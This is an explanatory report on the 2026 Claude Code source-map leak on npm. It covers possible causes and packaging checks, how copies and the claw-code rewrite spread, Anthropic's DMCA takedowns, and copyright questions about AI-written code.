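A forgotten line in .npmignore could explain the leak, but other mistakes fit equally well. Anthropic may normally copy a few chosen files into a clean folder and publish that folder. It would then need no .npmignore, and the mistake would have been in the copying. Or the release build may normally make no source map, and someone may have switched maps on while investigating a fault.

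The forgotten `*.map` line in .npmignore also doesn't explain why the leak happened in version 2.1.88. If the line had never been there, the releases just before 2.1.88 would have had the same gap, yet the reports of the leak don't describe maps in them. Something else must have changed for this release, unless someone had just deleted the line. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, referred to a manual step in the release, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, but the quoted posts don't mention .npmignore. *YouTube Summaries*, a digest of online videos, combines the two explanations, so Cherny appears to confirm the missing line.

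Both of the older package.json files contain a safeguard against unauthorised publishing. npm runs a package's "prepare" script before publishing, and Anthropic's script stops with the message "Direct publishing is not allowed" unless the variable AUTHORIZED is set. In version 1.0.122 the message refers the developer to the script publish-external.sh, and in 2.1.41 to the documentation for a release workflow. Anthropic therefore had an approved way to publish and had considered that employees might bypass it. But the safeguard only checks for authorisation, so it would not stop an authorised release that contained an extra 59.8 MB file.

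### Was it a bug in Bun?

Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, which it owns. At the time of the leak, Bun had an unfixed bug involving source maps, reported 20 days earlier, on 11 March 2026, as issue 28001. NodeSource believed this bug caused the build to generate a source map.

Bun includes both the bundler that Anthropic uses and a web server, and the bug is in the server. The server bundles the JavaScript from a developer's web page and sends the result to visitors' browsers. According to Bun's *Fullstack dev server* page, source maps are off in production, meaning on a site open to real users.

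The server did not behave as promised. Bun's automated account, robobun (2026), in *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles*, traced the fault to a line that turned maps on in every case, so visitors could download a site's map even if its developer had set `development: false`. robobun wrote the fix with Claude Code and added a test that starts a production server, requests the map and checks for a "not found" reply. The existing version of Bun failed the test, which confirmed the bug. On 23 March the fix was still waiting for approval.

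Claude Code runs in a terminal and has no web page for this server to send. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, made this point in a reply that AkitaOnRails quotes: "This has nothing to do with claude code." Cherny also wrote that the leak "was not related to bun".

Sumner and Cherny both worked for Anthropic, so they had a reason to defend its software, but the fix supports their account. Apart from the test, it changes only HTMLBundle.zig, which is part of the web server. A fault there would expose source maps to a site's visitors but wouldn't put cli.js.map in a folder that npm was about to pack. *Undercover mode, decoy tools, and a 3,167-line function*, a developer's post about the leaked code, rejected the theory for the same reason and called the actual cause unexplained.

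InfoQ and AkitaOnRails make a separate claim, that Bun generates source maps by default. Bun's documentation lists the default as "none". The confusion may come from the command line, where typing `--sourcemap` without a value selects "linked". *YouTube Summaries* reports that Bun's real default was "linked" despite the documentation. Anyone could test this by building a small program with the version of Bun current in March 2026, but none of these accounts describes a test.

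Even if Bun does generate source maps by default, that explains little about the leak. The default would have affected every release Anthropic built with Bun, so the company would already have needed a way to keep the maps out. It would still be unclear why that failed on 31 March.

The end of the leaked cli.js might help explain how the map got into the package. A "linked" map leaves a comment there with the map's filename, while an "external" map leaves only an identifier that matches one in the map. An "external" map would suggest that Anthropic made the file deliberately, perhaps to decode error reports, and meant to keep it private. A "linked" map would look more like the result of a debugging option that someone had left on.

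### Which checks would have caught it?

The map was hard to miss for anyone who looked. *Claude Code Leak: Source Maps Expose Weak Codebase*, a short summary page, gives the size of cli.js as 13 MB, which would make the map more than four times as large as the program it described. The command `npm pack --dry-run` lists the files that npm would pack, with their sizes, without creating the archive. Two of its lines would have looked roughly like this:

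```
13.0MB  cli.js
59.8MB  cli.js.map
```

The table compares this listing with some automatic checks. The middle column shows the actual case, and the right-hand column shows what would have happened if the bundler had used the "inline" setting, which stores the map inside cli.js in an encoding that makes the map a third larger. The 59.8 MB map would take up about 80 MB, and cli.js would grow to about 93 MB.

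| Check | Separate 59.8 MB map | Same map inside cli.js |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-run listing | caught, if someone reads it | visible only as a much larger cli.js |
| "files" list naming cli.js | kept out | missed |
| "files" list naming the whole folder | missed | missed |
| Limit of 20 MB per file | caught | caught |
| Scan for names ending in .map | caught | missed |

NodeSource says that checking the contents takes about ten seconds, which is a fair estimate for a single release. But Claude Code went through 47 version numbers between 2.1.41 and 2.1.88, and a person who has read the same short list dozens of times will probably start to skim it. The list can also go out of date if someone rebuilds the program between the dry run and the upload.

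A "files" list that names individual files is the strictest protection against stray files, including ones that nobody thought to prohibit. Mistakes in it are also easier to notice than mistakes in an ignore file. If a developer leaves a necessary file off the list, the program breaks and users complain, whereas a program with a line missing from .npmignore still works, so the mistake can go unnoticed until a stranger finds it. The only advantage npm's guide mentions is that a list of permitted files is sometimes easier to maintain than a list of prohibited ones.

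A size limit is the only automatic check in the table that catches both versions of the map. But it would miss the map of a small program, and someone has to raise the limit as the product grows. The limit should apply to the unpacked files, because source code compresses well and a large map adds much less to the compressed archive.

A scan for .map files is the cheapest check to automate. It works best on the finished archive, since `npm publish` accepts an archive as well as a folder, and the developer can then upload the very file that passed:

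```sh
npm pack
if tar -tzf example-agent-1.0.0.tgz | grep -q '\.map$'; then
  echo "The package contains a source map"
  exit 1
fi
npm publish example-agent-1.0.0.tgz
```

The first command creates the archive. The next lines list its contents and stop the release if any file name ends in .map. The script could also check for an inline map by searching cli.js for `sourceMappingURL=data:`, the text that introduces one. Searching for "sourcesContent" wouldn't work, because the word isn't readable in the encoded map.

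Scanning the archive and using a "files" list that names each file would together have prevented the leak, and neither depends on someone paying attention at release time. Turning off source maps would also have worked, but Anthropic would lose readable error reports. It could keep those reports by writing the map to a folder outside the one it publishes.

### How common are such mistakes?

DevOps Daily claims that source maps, test data and similar files reach the public "more often than anyone wants to admit", but gives no count. Claude Code had reportedly shipped source maps in 2025. The Bun bug also affected other people's websites, and for longer than the March report suggests. An automated comment under the fix points to a much older report, number 19241, with the same cause.

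npm's rules can let other sensitive files into a package too. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes one that Claude Code creates on its users' computers. When a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves the exact text, including any password or access key, in .claude/settings.local.json inside the project folder. npm doesn't exclude the .claude folder by default, so a developer who publishes the project can publish these credentials with it. This is arguably worse than leaking a source map, because a stranger can use a working key immediately. IT Brief UK reports that researchers advise excluding the folder and doing a dry run before each release, and says that developers who already use a "files" list should still check.

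By version 2.1.196, Anthropic had reduced the main Claude Code package to a small launcher with eight files, none of them cli.js or a source map, according to the listing in Tech Dev Notes' *cli-wrapper.cjs*. The program now comes as a native binary, a file of machine code, in a separate npm package for each type of computer. npm chooses the files for those packages by the same rules, so a source map left in one of their folders could still be published.

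## How did copies spread within hours?

Version 2.1.88 had been on npm for nearly ten hours when Shou's post drew attention to it. Within hours, people had put copies on GitHub that Anthropic couldn't remove by withdrawing the package. Most of the very large numbers reported for the spread probably describe a single repository, whose owner soon replaced the leaked code with a Python rewrite.

### When did Anthropic upload the package?

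*Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026), an article on a developer's personal site, reports that Anthropic published version 2.1.88 at 22:36:48 UTC on 30 March. The article takes this time from the npm registry's timestamps, as read on 5 April.

That was 6:36 pm in New York and 3:36 pm in California. But VentureBeat wrote on 31 March that the package went live "earlier this morning", and Ars Technica, quoted by Daring Fireball, also said Anthropic published it early that morning. Time zones can't explain the difference, because it was already 31 March in Berlin and Tokyo but not anywhere in the United States. The reporters may have assumed that the release came shortly before Shou's post, or relied on Anthropic's statement, which said the release happened "earlier today".

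Other evidence supports the registry's time. Penligent found that Anthropic's changelog and GitHub releases page both date 2.1.88 to 30 March. The manifest for its standalone version gives a build time of 22:06 UTC, half an hour before the npm upload. The next four releases in the registry's list also went out between about 3:30 and 5:10 pm California time, so an upload in the early hours would have been unusual.

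CloudInsight's *Claude Code Source Leak Explained* (2026) puts the upload at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, probably confusing it with an unrelated attack on axios, an npm package that Claude Code uses. According to InfoQ, malicious versions of axios were on npm from 00:21 to 03:29 UTC that night. VentureBeat says the attack came hours before the leak, but by the registry's timestamp, Claude Code 2.1.88 had been up for an hour and 44 minutes when the attack began.

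Shou posted at 4:23 am Eastern, which was 08:23 UTC. Some later timelines list the post as 04:23 alongside the UTC times of the axios attack, which makes the discovery look four hours earlier than it was.

### The rest of the day

VentureBeat and Axios both say the code spread within hours, but the exact time of the first GitHub copies is unclear. *Anthropic Left 512,000 Lines of TypeScript in a Public npm Package* (Sharma, 2026) describes a repository with the full source that had over 1,100 stars and 1,900 forks within hours of the post.

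Anthropic's statement had probably gone out by 18:15 UTC, because Fortune (2026) quotes it in a report stamped 2:15 pm Eastern.

The withdrawal from npm is harder to date. CodePawl, writing on 31 March, found the map "still sitting in the npm registry". One later timeline puts the withdrawal at about 8 am and another puts it in the evening. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* says that the code already had more than 41,500 forks when Anthropic pulled the package. At 16:33 UTC, チャエン (2026) (Chaen), a Japanese executive who posts AI news on X, reported 50,000 forks. If both figures are right and describe the same repository, Anthropic withdrew the package before 16:33 UTC. This inference is weak because both figures are rounded and one has no stated source.

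| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March, 22:36 | Anthropic uploads 2.1.88 | npm timestamp in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* |
| 31 March, by 08:23 | Shou posts on X | VentureBeat, converted from Eastern time |
| 31 March, within hours of the post | first GitHub copies | VentureBeat, Axios, Sharma |
| 31 March, probably by 18:15 | Anthropic issues its statement | time stamp on Fortune's report |
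| 31 March, hour unknown | Anthropic withdraws 2.1.88 | after CodePawl's post |
| 31 March, 23:32 | Anthropic uploads 2.1.89 | npm timestamp in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* |

Anthropic released the replacement almost 25 hours after the faulty version, at about the usual time of day for a release. It seems to have withdrawn 2.1.88 to deal with the emergency and then fixed the package in its next ordinary update.

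### How people copied the code

At first, people could get the code by downloading the package and extracting the files from the map. Customers who installed or updated Claude Code from npm while 2.1.88 was available also received the map, most of them presumably without noticing.

Shou's link made copying much easier because people could download the source code as a zip archive without using npm or knowing what a source map was. The link worked the same way regardless of who owned the archive.

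Someone could then create a GitHub repository and upload the files in a few minutes. Other users could copy the repository by forking it. When a user clicks the fork button, GitHub makes a copy on its own servers under that user's account. The fork contains the repository and its history as they were at that moment, and it doesn't change if the owner of the original later deletes files. GitHub records which repository the fork came from.

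Users could also clone the repository, downloading it and its history to their own computers. They could then upload the clone as a new repository, and GitHub would have no record of where it came from. One reader commenting on Martin's Slashdot summary reported that the code had already been removed from the linked GitHub page, but a simple search turned up several other copies.

The code may also have reached Anthropic's own GitHub account. Anthropic's public repository for Claude Code didn't contain the source code, but outsiders can propose changes to it through pull requests. A reader commented under Kilo Code's *Claude Code Source Leak: A Timeline* (2026) that someone had submitted the leaked files this way. The reader also said that the request was closed without being accepted, but that the files could still be viewed at an address under Anthropic's name, and that at least three similar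 requests were open. This is plausible because GitHub keeps the contents of closed pull requests, but the comment is the only evidence for it here.

Some people put copies on other hosts. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* mentions decentralised platforms "that don't respond to takedown notices", but doesn't name any. On these platforms, many people store the files on their own computers, so no single company can delete every copy.

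Another reader of Kilo Code's timeline warned that any of the many copies might be fake or altered. People can still check a complete copy of the package against a hash that a public catalogue of Linux software recorded before the withdrawal. If the hashes match, the copy is almost certainly genuine. This doesn't work for a repository that contains only the extracted source files, because the hash covers the whole package.

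### What withdrawing a version from npm does

When someone installs a package, npm looks up the version in the registry and downloads its archive from a fixed web address. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* reports that by 5 April the address for 2.1.88 returned "404 Not Found", so new users couldn't download it from npm. The registry still listed the version and its publication time.

A publisher can also deprecate a version, which makes npm warn anyone who installs it but leaves the download working. At least one account says that Anthropic only deprecated 2.1.88. That may have been true at first, but the 404 shows that the archive was gone by 5 April.

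Neither step affects copies that people already have. npm cannot delete files from a customer's computer, and it normally keeps downloaded archives in a local cache to speed up reinstallation. Many companies also run their own servers that store npm packages for their staff, and these can keep supplying a version after the registry removes it.

CodePawl says that someone recovered the code from a text editor's undo history after Anthropic withdrew an earlier package with source maps in February 2025.

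By the time Anthropic withdrew the version from npm, people who wanted the code could already get it elsewhere. Withdrawing it was still worthwhile because it stopped npm from distributing the map to new customers and removed the one source that everybody could trust to be genuine.

### The repository that became claw-code

One of the first GitHub copies was on the account of Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer. The Wall Street Journal had earlier profiled Jin as an exceptionally heavy user of Claude Code who had used 25 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in a year. Within hours, the repository had been renamed claw-code, and its contents were a Python program.

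According to *Claw Code*, the project's introduction, Jin's girlfriend in Korea worried that Anthropic might take legal action over "just having the code on my machine", so Jin "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and published the result before sunrise.

Jin produced the rewrite using oh-my-codex, a tool that coordinates OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One of its modes ran code reviews in parallel, and another kept the agent working in a loop with checks on the design. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* says that Jin "almost certainly" used Claude for the rewrite, but Jin's account contradicts this. Kilo Code overstates the scope by saying that Jin rewrote the entire codebase, since Jin claims to have rewritten only the core features.

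Jin reportedly woke at 4 am. This can't have been Korean time, because 4 am on 31 March in Korea was before Anthropic uploaded the package, and 4 am on 1 April was after チャエン described the finished rewrite. On the west coast of North America, 4 am was 11:00 UTC and sunrise was a little before 14:00 UTC, which would fit the other known times well.

The project's best-known claim, that its repository passed 50,000 stars within two hours of publication, fits the other evidence less well. The claim appears in UltraWorkers' *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, a later version of the project's page. チャエン reported nearly 40,000 stars at 16:33 UTC, so the claim can be true only if the repository was published after about 14:30 UTC, when the sun was up across the mainland United States. Perhaps the two hours start from a relaunch under the new name, or チャエン's count was already out of date when it was posted.

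### What the views, stars and forks measured

The Hacker News reported 28.8 million views for Shou's post on X, and Kilo Code reported over 32 million. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. One person can account for several views, and most viewers of a popular post don't follow its link, so these figures show how widely the news spread but not how many people obtained the code.

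A star on GitHub is a public bookmark that users can add without downloading anything. A fork creates a copy, so the fork count comes closest of these measures to the number of copies. But it leaves out clones, zip downloads and separate uploads, and it includes forks people made after the contents changed.

| When | Stars | Forks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, within hours of the post | 1,100 | 1,900 | Sharma |
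| 31 March, 16:33 UTC | nearly 40,000 | 50,000 | チャエン |
| about 1 April | 84,000 | 82,000 | The Hacker News |
| about 1 April, probably later | 105,000 | not given | Kilo Code |
| later, undated | 161,396 | 101,024 | UltraWorkers |

The Hacker News updated its article on 3 April, but the figures are probably from 1 April, because Kilo Code repeats them in a post that refers to "yesterday's leak".

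The first two rows list more forks than stars. Popular projects normally have far more stars, since most people who like a project have no reason to copy it. Many users probably expected the code to disappear and wanted to save it first.

Claw-code was almost certainly the same repository as the one with 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks that has been reported as a mirror of the leak, counted at a different time. The Hacker News says the leaked code was still available in the repository with 84,000 stars. Kilo Code treats that repository as the main mirror and claw-code as a separate project with 105,000 stars. But Claw Times, a site that covered claw-code's launch, quotes a press release that gives it 72,000 stars and 72,600 forks, so 84,000 and 82,000 are about what one would expect a little later. The takedown figures are also evidence for this. Kilo Code says GitHub disabled a little over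 8,100 repositories after Anthropic's copyright notice, and a mirror with 82,000 forks would have had ten times as many.

If so, the most-starred repository no longer held the original code when The Hacker News counted it, because チャエン had already described it as a complete Python rewrite on the afternoon of 31 March. Adding new files to a repository doesn't by itself erase the old ones from its history, where anyone can still open them. But the Slashdot reader who found the code gone, apparently from this repository, said the owner had also removed it from the history.

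GitHub keeps a repository's stars and forks when its owner renames it or replaces its contents. Some of claw-code's stars may therefore have been for the leaked code, and forks made before the code was replaced would still contain it. Nobody appears to have counted those forks. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* reports 41,500 forks and *Inside Claude Code* reports "more than 40,000", but the share that contains Anthropic's TypeScript is unknown.

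The fork count stopped at about 101,000 because the project locked its repository while transferring it to new owners. According to the comment under Kilo Code's timeline, nobody could fork it during that time. The repository continued to gain stars.

### Was claw-code a clean-room rewrite?

Jin calls claw-code a "clean-room Python rewrite". In the usual sense, a clean-room rewrite needs two groups of people. The first studies the original program and describes what it does, without copying its code. The second, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description. A lawyer often checks what passes between them. Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to make a compatible version of the basic software in IBM's personal computer.

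The separation matters because copyright protects the way a program is written but not the ideas behind it. If the second group's code resembles the original, the company can show that the group had no opportunity to copy it.

By Jin's own description, claw-code had no such separation. Jin had the leaked code, and the same Codex session ran "from reading the original harness structure to producing a working Python tree with tests". Rewriting the code in Python doesn't make up for the lack of separation, since a close translation of a program can infringe its copyright, as a translation of a novel can.

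*Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* overstates the case by concluding that Anthropic "can't touch" the rewrites because they are clean-room work. A rewrite can be lawful without a clean room if it takes only ideas and general structure, but deciding this would require comparing the two programs. チャエン's description of the project as a legal grey area seems more accurate.

Jin soon began another port, to the programming language Rust, and the Python code that started the argument is now a small part of the project. In a July 2026 copy of UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, 96.2% of the code is Rust and 3.4% is Python.

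## Did Anthropic's copyright notices remove the copies?

GitHub removed some copies after Anthropic's notice, but others stayed online, as did the Python rewrite, claw-code. GitHub first disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of which contained no leaked code. After Anthropic narrowed its request to one well-known copy and 96 of its forks, GitHub restored the rest.

### How a takedown notice works

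The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, protects websites from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they follow certain rules, such as promptly removing material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. Websites have a strong reason to comply, since a single infringement claim can bring damages of up to $150,000, according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*.

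GitHub expects copyright owners to investigate before they send a notice, including whether the copying is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission. GitHub checks little beyond whether the notice is complete. If the owner objects to only part of a repository, GitHub gives the user about one business day to change it. If the owner says the whole repository infringes, GitHub disables it without that delay.

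A user who thinks a takedown was a mistake can send GitHub a counter notice. GitHub then restores the repository unless the copyright owner shows within 10 to 14 days that it has gone to court. A user who did nothing wrong could lose access for a week and a half, unless the copyright owner withdraws the notice sooner.

Until October 2014, disabling a repository on GitHub automatically disabled every fork linked to it. In *A Better DMCA Process*, GitHub ended this practice and began requiring copyright owners to name each fork, reasoning that a fork may differ significantly from its parent.

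GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories, which would be hard to review in full. It may disable the whole network if the copyright owner has reviewed a representative number of forks and states under oath that all or most of them infringe to the same extent as the parent.

### One notice, 8,100 repositories

GitHub received Anthropic's notice late on Tuesday, 31 March. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that the notice named nirholas/claude-code, where the user nirholas had posted the leaked source, and nearly 100 forks. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer claimed that the entire repository infringed and that most forks infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied its exception for large networks and disabled about 8,100 repositories.

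Developers soon complained that GitHub had disabled their forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which didn't contain the program's source code. Theo, known online as t3.gg, had only edited a skill (a set of instructions for the agent). Daniel San's fork held skills, examples and documentation. Danila Poyarkov reported a takedown just for forking the public repository.

GitHub's action could reach these forks only if they were in the same network as nirholas/claude-code. The likely explanation is that nirholas forked Anthropic's public repository and then added the leaked files. The network would have looked like this:

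```
anthropics/claude-code         Anthropic's public files
├── an ordinary fork           the same public files
└── nirholas/claude-code       leaked source added
    └── a fork of the leak     leaked source
```

GitHub links a fork to its parent no matter what the fork's owner later puts in it. Someone at Anthropic who checked only the forks of nirholas/claude-code would have found leaked code in them and might not have realised that the network also included thousands of ordinary forks.

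Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the takedown to nirholas/claude-code and the 96 forks it had listed, about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* describes this as a partial retraction. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that the request came within hours and allowed GitHub to reinstate the other repositories.

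Boris Cherny wrote that the takedowns of legitimate forks were "not intentional" and that Anthropic had been working with GitHub to fix them. Thariq Shihipar, another member of the Claude Code team, called the episode "a communication mistake". Gergely Orosz, who writes a software engineering newsletter, called it DMCA abuse and said such a takedown was "neither OK, nor legal".

Orosz is right that Anthropic had no copyright claim against a fork that contained only what Anthropic had chosen to publish. It is less clear whether the notice was illegal. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns of damages for knowing misrepresentation, and an honest mistake about the network wouldn't qualify. But if PiunikaWeb's account of the notice is right, GitHub did what Anthropic invited it to do in its statement, so "a communication mistake" is a generous description. GitHub shares some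 responsibility, since its policy allows it to disable a large network but doesn't require it to.

Some critics objected to the takedown system itself. On the blog Pluralistic (2026), Cory Doctorow complained that the law lets companies remove material without evidence or a court order. The 8,100 repositories illustrate the danger, although a court order would probably have come too late to slow copies that spread within hours. Jenkins mentions a proposal from developers that senders of notices pay a refundable deposit. This might discourage careless notices from small companies, but a deposit that an independent programmer could afford would hardly deter Anthropic.

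Anthropic's single notice briefly disabled about 8,100 repositories, but Jenkins and others also describe the event as 8,100 separate notices. That can't be right, because GitHub processed only 2,661 notices in all of 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. Those notices affected 47,228 repositories, about six times as many as Anthropic's one notice.

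### What stayed online?

Freire (2026) writes in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that Anthropic's requests removed more than 8,000 copies of the leaked code. That figure is much too high, because GitHub reinstated nearly all of the repositories, many of which never held the code. The narrowed notice covered 97 repositories. Some of the others, such as forks made after Anthropic compiled its list, may also have contained leaked code.

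The notice also didn't cover claw-code, which apparently held only Sigrid Jin's Python rewrite by then, or the forks people had made of Jin's repository before the rewrite.

| Copies | Could a notice to GitHub remove them? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| nirholas/claude-code and 96 named forks | yes | GitHub disabled them |
| other forks of nirholas/claude-code | yes, if the notice covers them | GitHub disabled them, then probably restored them |
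| early forks of Jin's repository | yes, if the notice covers them | unknown |
| separate uploads to GitHub | yes, but Anthropic has to find them | unknown |
| claw-code | only if it infringes | still online in July 2026 |
| copies on decentralised platforms | no | still available in mid-April |
| files on people's own computers | no | unknown |

PiunikaWeb wrote on 1 April that the leaked files had become harder to find, so the notice probably stopped some casual readers, but determined ones could still get the code. Freire reported two weeks later that decentralised sites were still hosting it, and *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (Gregg and Koustenis, 2026) adds that it was circulating in private channels.

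There is much less evidence for the rest of 2026. The ecosyste.ms catalogue lists GitHub repositories of recovered source code, but an entry can remain after its repository is gone. Nobody seems to have published a later count of the copies on GitHub.

### Does copyright protect code that an AI wrote?

US copyright law recognises only human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said an AI system had made without traditional human authorship. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

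Four weeks later, Anthropic was asserting copyright in a program that Claude had largely written. Jenkins cites a report that "around 90%" of Claude Code was written with Claude Code. Gregg and Koustenis note that Anthropic's lead engineer had said recent contributions were written entirely by the AI. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote?* raises the question of whether a company can send a takedown notice for code that copyright may not protect.

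Freire thinks it can, because people can own their contributions to a work made with AI. Anthropic's engineers may have chosen which of Claude's code to keep, revised it and decided how to arrange the files. Copyright could cover those choices even if it didn't cover every line. *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), by the law firm Venable, is stricter about code that an AI largely created, which it considers unprotectable, but it also accepts that human selection, arrangement and editing may qualify.

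The 90% figure can't settle the matter. One engineer might specify a function in detail, reject two attempts and rework the third. Another might ask for a feature and accept whatever comes back. The first has a much better claim to authorship, but the number of lines Claude wrote could be almost the same in both cases.

A pending case could help show how much human direction is enough for copyright. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and is suing over the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. In its *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026), the government argues that Midjourney's output isn't copyrightable and that Allen only modestly revised it. Allen argues that the office applied the wrong legal standard when it discounted his extensive work with Midjourney. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted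 Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still before the court on 7 July.

If Allen wins, it would help Anthropic argue that engineers count as authors of code they generated with detailed prompts. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to rely on what its engineers wrote, edited and arranged themselves.

That may well be enough against the direct copies. Someone who copies the entire program also copies every part that a person wrote, so Anthropic would need copyright in only some of it. The argument in *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* is reasonable for individual files that Claude wrote with little guidance, but much weaker for the complete program. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, also challenges the popular belief that anyone may copy whatever an AI made.

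The takedown didn't test any of this, because GitHub doesn't investigate whether copyright exists in the code. The owner of one of the 97 repositories could have challenged the takedown with a counter notice. Anthropic would then have had to either sue and defend its authorship in court or let GitHub restore the copy. Jenkins, Freire, and Gregg and Koustenis don't mention anyone trying this.

### Does a rewrite in another language infringe?

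Gregg and Koustenis explain that to win a case against claw-code, Anthropic would have to prove both that Jin copied from the protected program and that the result is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects.

Copying would be the easier of these to prove, since Jin's coding agent worked from the leaked harness. Gregg and Koustenis argue that it doesn't matter whether Jin personally read the code line by line, because the AI that wrote the new version took the original as input. No court has decided whether such a process can count as independent creation.

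Similarity is harder to judge. Courts compare the structure and organisation of programs as well as their text, but they disregard shared ideas, such as asking permission before running a command. Anthropic has a better case if claw-code is divided into the same hundreds of functions as the original, in the same order and with the same internal logic.

Jin's process lacked the safeguards used in the leading precedent, *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Altai, a software company, had discovered that one of its programs contained code an employee had copied from a competitor. It locked the original away, excluded that employee and gave the rewrite to programmers who had never worked on the earlier version. The appeals court found that the new version didn't infringe copyright, but it sent the trade secret claims back to a lower court.

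Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* describes a more recent example, in which a developer used Claude to rewrite chardet, an established Python library, in about five days. The developer wrote a design document, started with an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the original source. The new version shared less than 1.3% of its code with the original. Even so, its independence is open to dispute, because Claude had already been exposed to chardet. Jin's case looks weaker, since the agent read the leaked program as part of its task.

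A low similarity score wouldn't necessarily clear claw-code of infringement either, because a Python translation would share little exact text with the TypeScript original even if it followed every function closely. The project says independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic source code, but that finding has the same limitation unless the auditors also compared the structure. Jenkins considers the project's claim legally untested without a direct comparison with Claude Code.

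Jin could also use Anthropic's reliance on Claude as a defence. If copyright doesn't protect some of the code Claude wrote, anyone may imitate that code, and Anthropic could object only to similarities to the parts people wrote. This argument is stronger for a rewrite than for a complete copy, because a rewrite might leave out or replace those parts.

Freire and Jenkins disagree somewhat about fair use. Freire expects the defence to be weak because the rewrite competes with Claude Code, takes effectively the whole program and comes from unpublished code. Jenkins is less certain and points to *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of Oracle's Java programming interfaces was fair. Programmers already knew those interfaces, so reusing them helped programmers apply their skills on a new platform. The decision would be less useful to someone who had reproduced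 a competitor's internal design.

Freire's point about the amount taken applies to the mirrors, but it may not apply to claw-code, because Jin claims to have rewritten only the core features.

The most relevant appeal ruling on AI-written code came in September 2026, in a case against GitHub over its coding assistant, Copilot. It concerned Section 1202 of the DMCA, which prohibits removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. According to Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove*, the court's view was that Copilot creates new code and doesn't strip information from copies. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision as a refusal to stretch a narrow rule. The ruling would help a developer facing the same claim, but it doesn't settle whether an AI-made rewrite infringes the copyright in the original program.

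### Did accidental publication change Anthropic's rights?

Anthropic kept its copyright when it uploaded the source map. A company can publish a work and still control who copies it, as book publishers do. People who downloaded version 2.1.88 from npm got their copy from Anthropic, but that gave them no general permission to redistribute the source.

The accidental release might affect a fair use defence, which is usually harder to make for unpublished work. Freire treats the code as unpublished because Anthropic never meant to release it. Jin's lawyers could reply that Anthropic had put it in a public package that anyone could download for most of a day.

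The leak did much more damage to trade secret protection, which covers valuable information that a company takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Venable warns that widespread disclosure can end this protection, and that companies should not "confuse takedown with recovery". A successful copyright notice can limit further copying, but competitors who have read about an unreleased feature still know about it.

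The lawyers disagree about how much Anthropic could still claim. In *The Claude Source Code Leak*, the Substack author theinnovationattorney argues that Anthropic's own disclosure severely weakens any trade secret case because it casts doubt on the company's precautions. Gregg and Koustenis think the outcome would depend on Anthropic's security as a whole and how quickly it responded. Anthropic could point out that it had a safeguard against unauthorised publishing and withdrew the package within a day or so, but the information was public by then. Its best remaining claims would probably concern material that wasn't in the package, such as the programs on its servers.

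Gregg and Koustenis reported that nobody had sued over claw-code by 8 April. There appears to have been no lawsuit or court ruling over the leaked code or its rewrites by early December 2026.

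## What did the exposed files reveal, and whom did that put at risk?

The files showed how Claude Code decides which actions to allow and how it remembers a project. They also contained unannounced features, so rivals got some design ideas and an early look at Anthropic's plans. The best-documented danger to the public came from criminals who disguised malware as the leaked code.

Many of the features in the files were not running on customers' computers. Programmers often write a feature before launch and keep it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off. *Inside Claude Code* reports that several flags compiled to "false" in the published build, so Anthropic had switched those features off before packaging the program. Zscaler counts 44 flags, more than 20 of them for features that had not shipped.

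| What readers found | Purpose | State in version 2.1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| tools and permission checks | carry out the model's requests or block them | working |
| layered memory | keeps notes on a project between sessions | working |
| decoy tools | spoil data that imitators collect | built in, controlled by a flag |
| undercover mode | keeps internal names out of public code | for Anthropic's own staff |
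| KAIROS and autoDream | work in the background | switched off |
| voice interface, Ultraplan (sends heavy tasks to the cloud), Buddy (a virtual pet) | various | switched off |

### Tools and permissions

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) counts 43 tools that Claude Code uses to carry out the model's requests. Claude Code describes only a core set to the model and lets it search for the others, which makes the initial prompt about 40% shorter.

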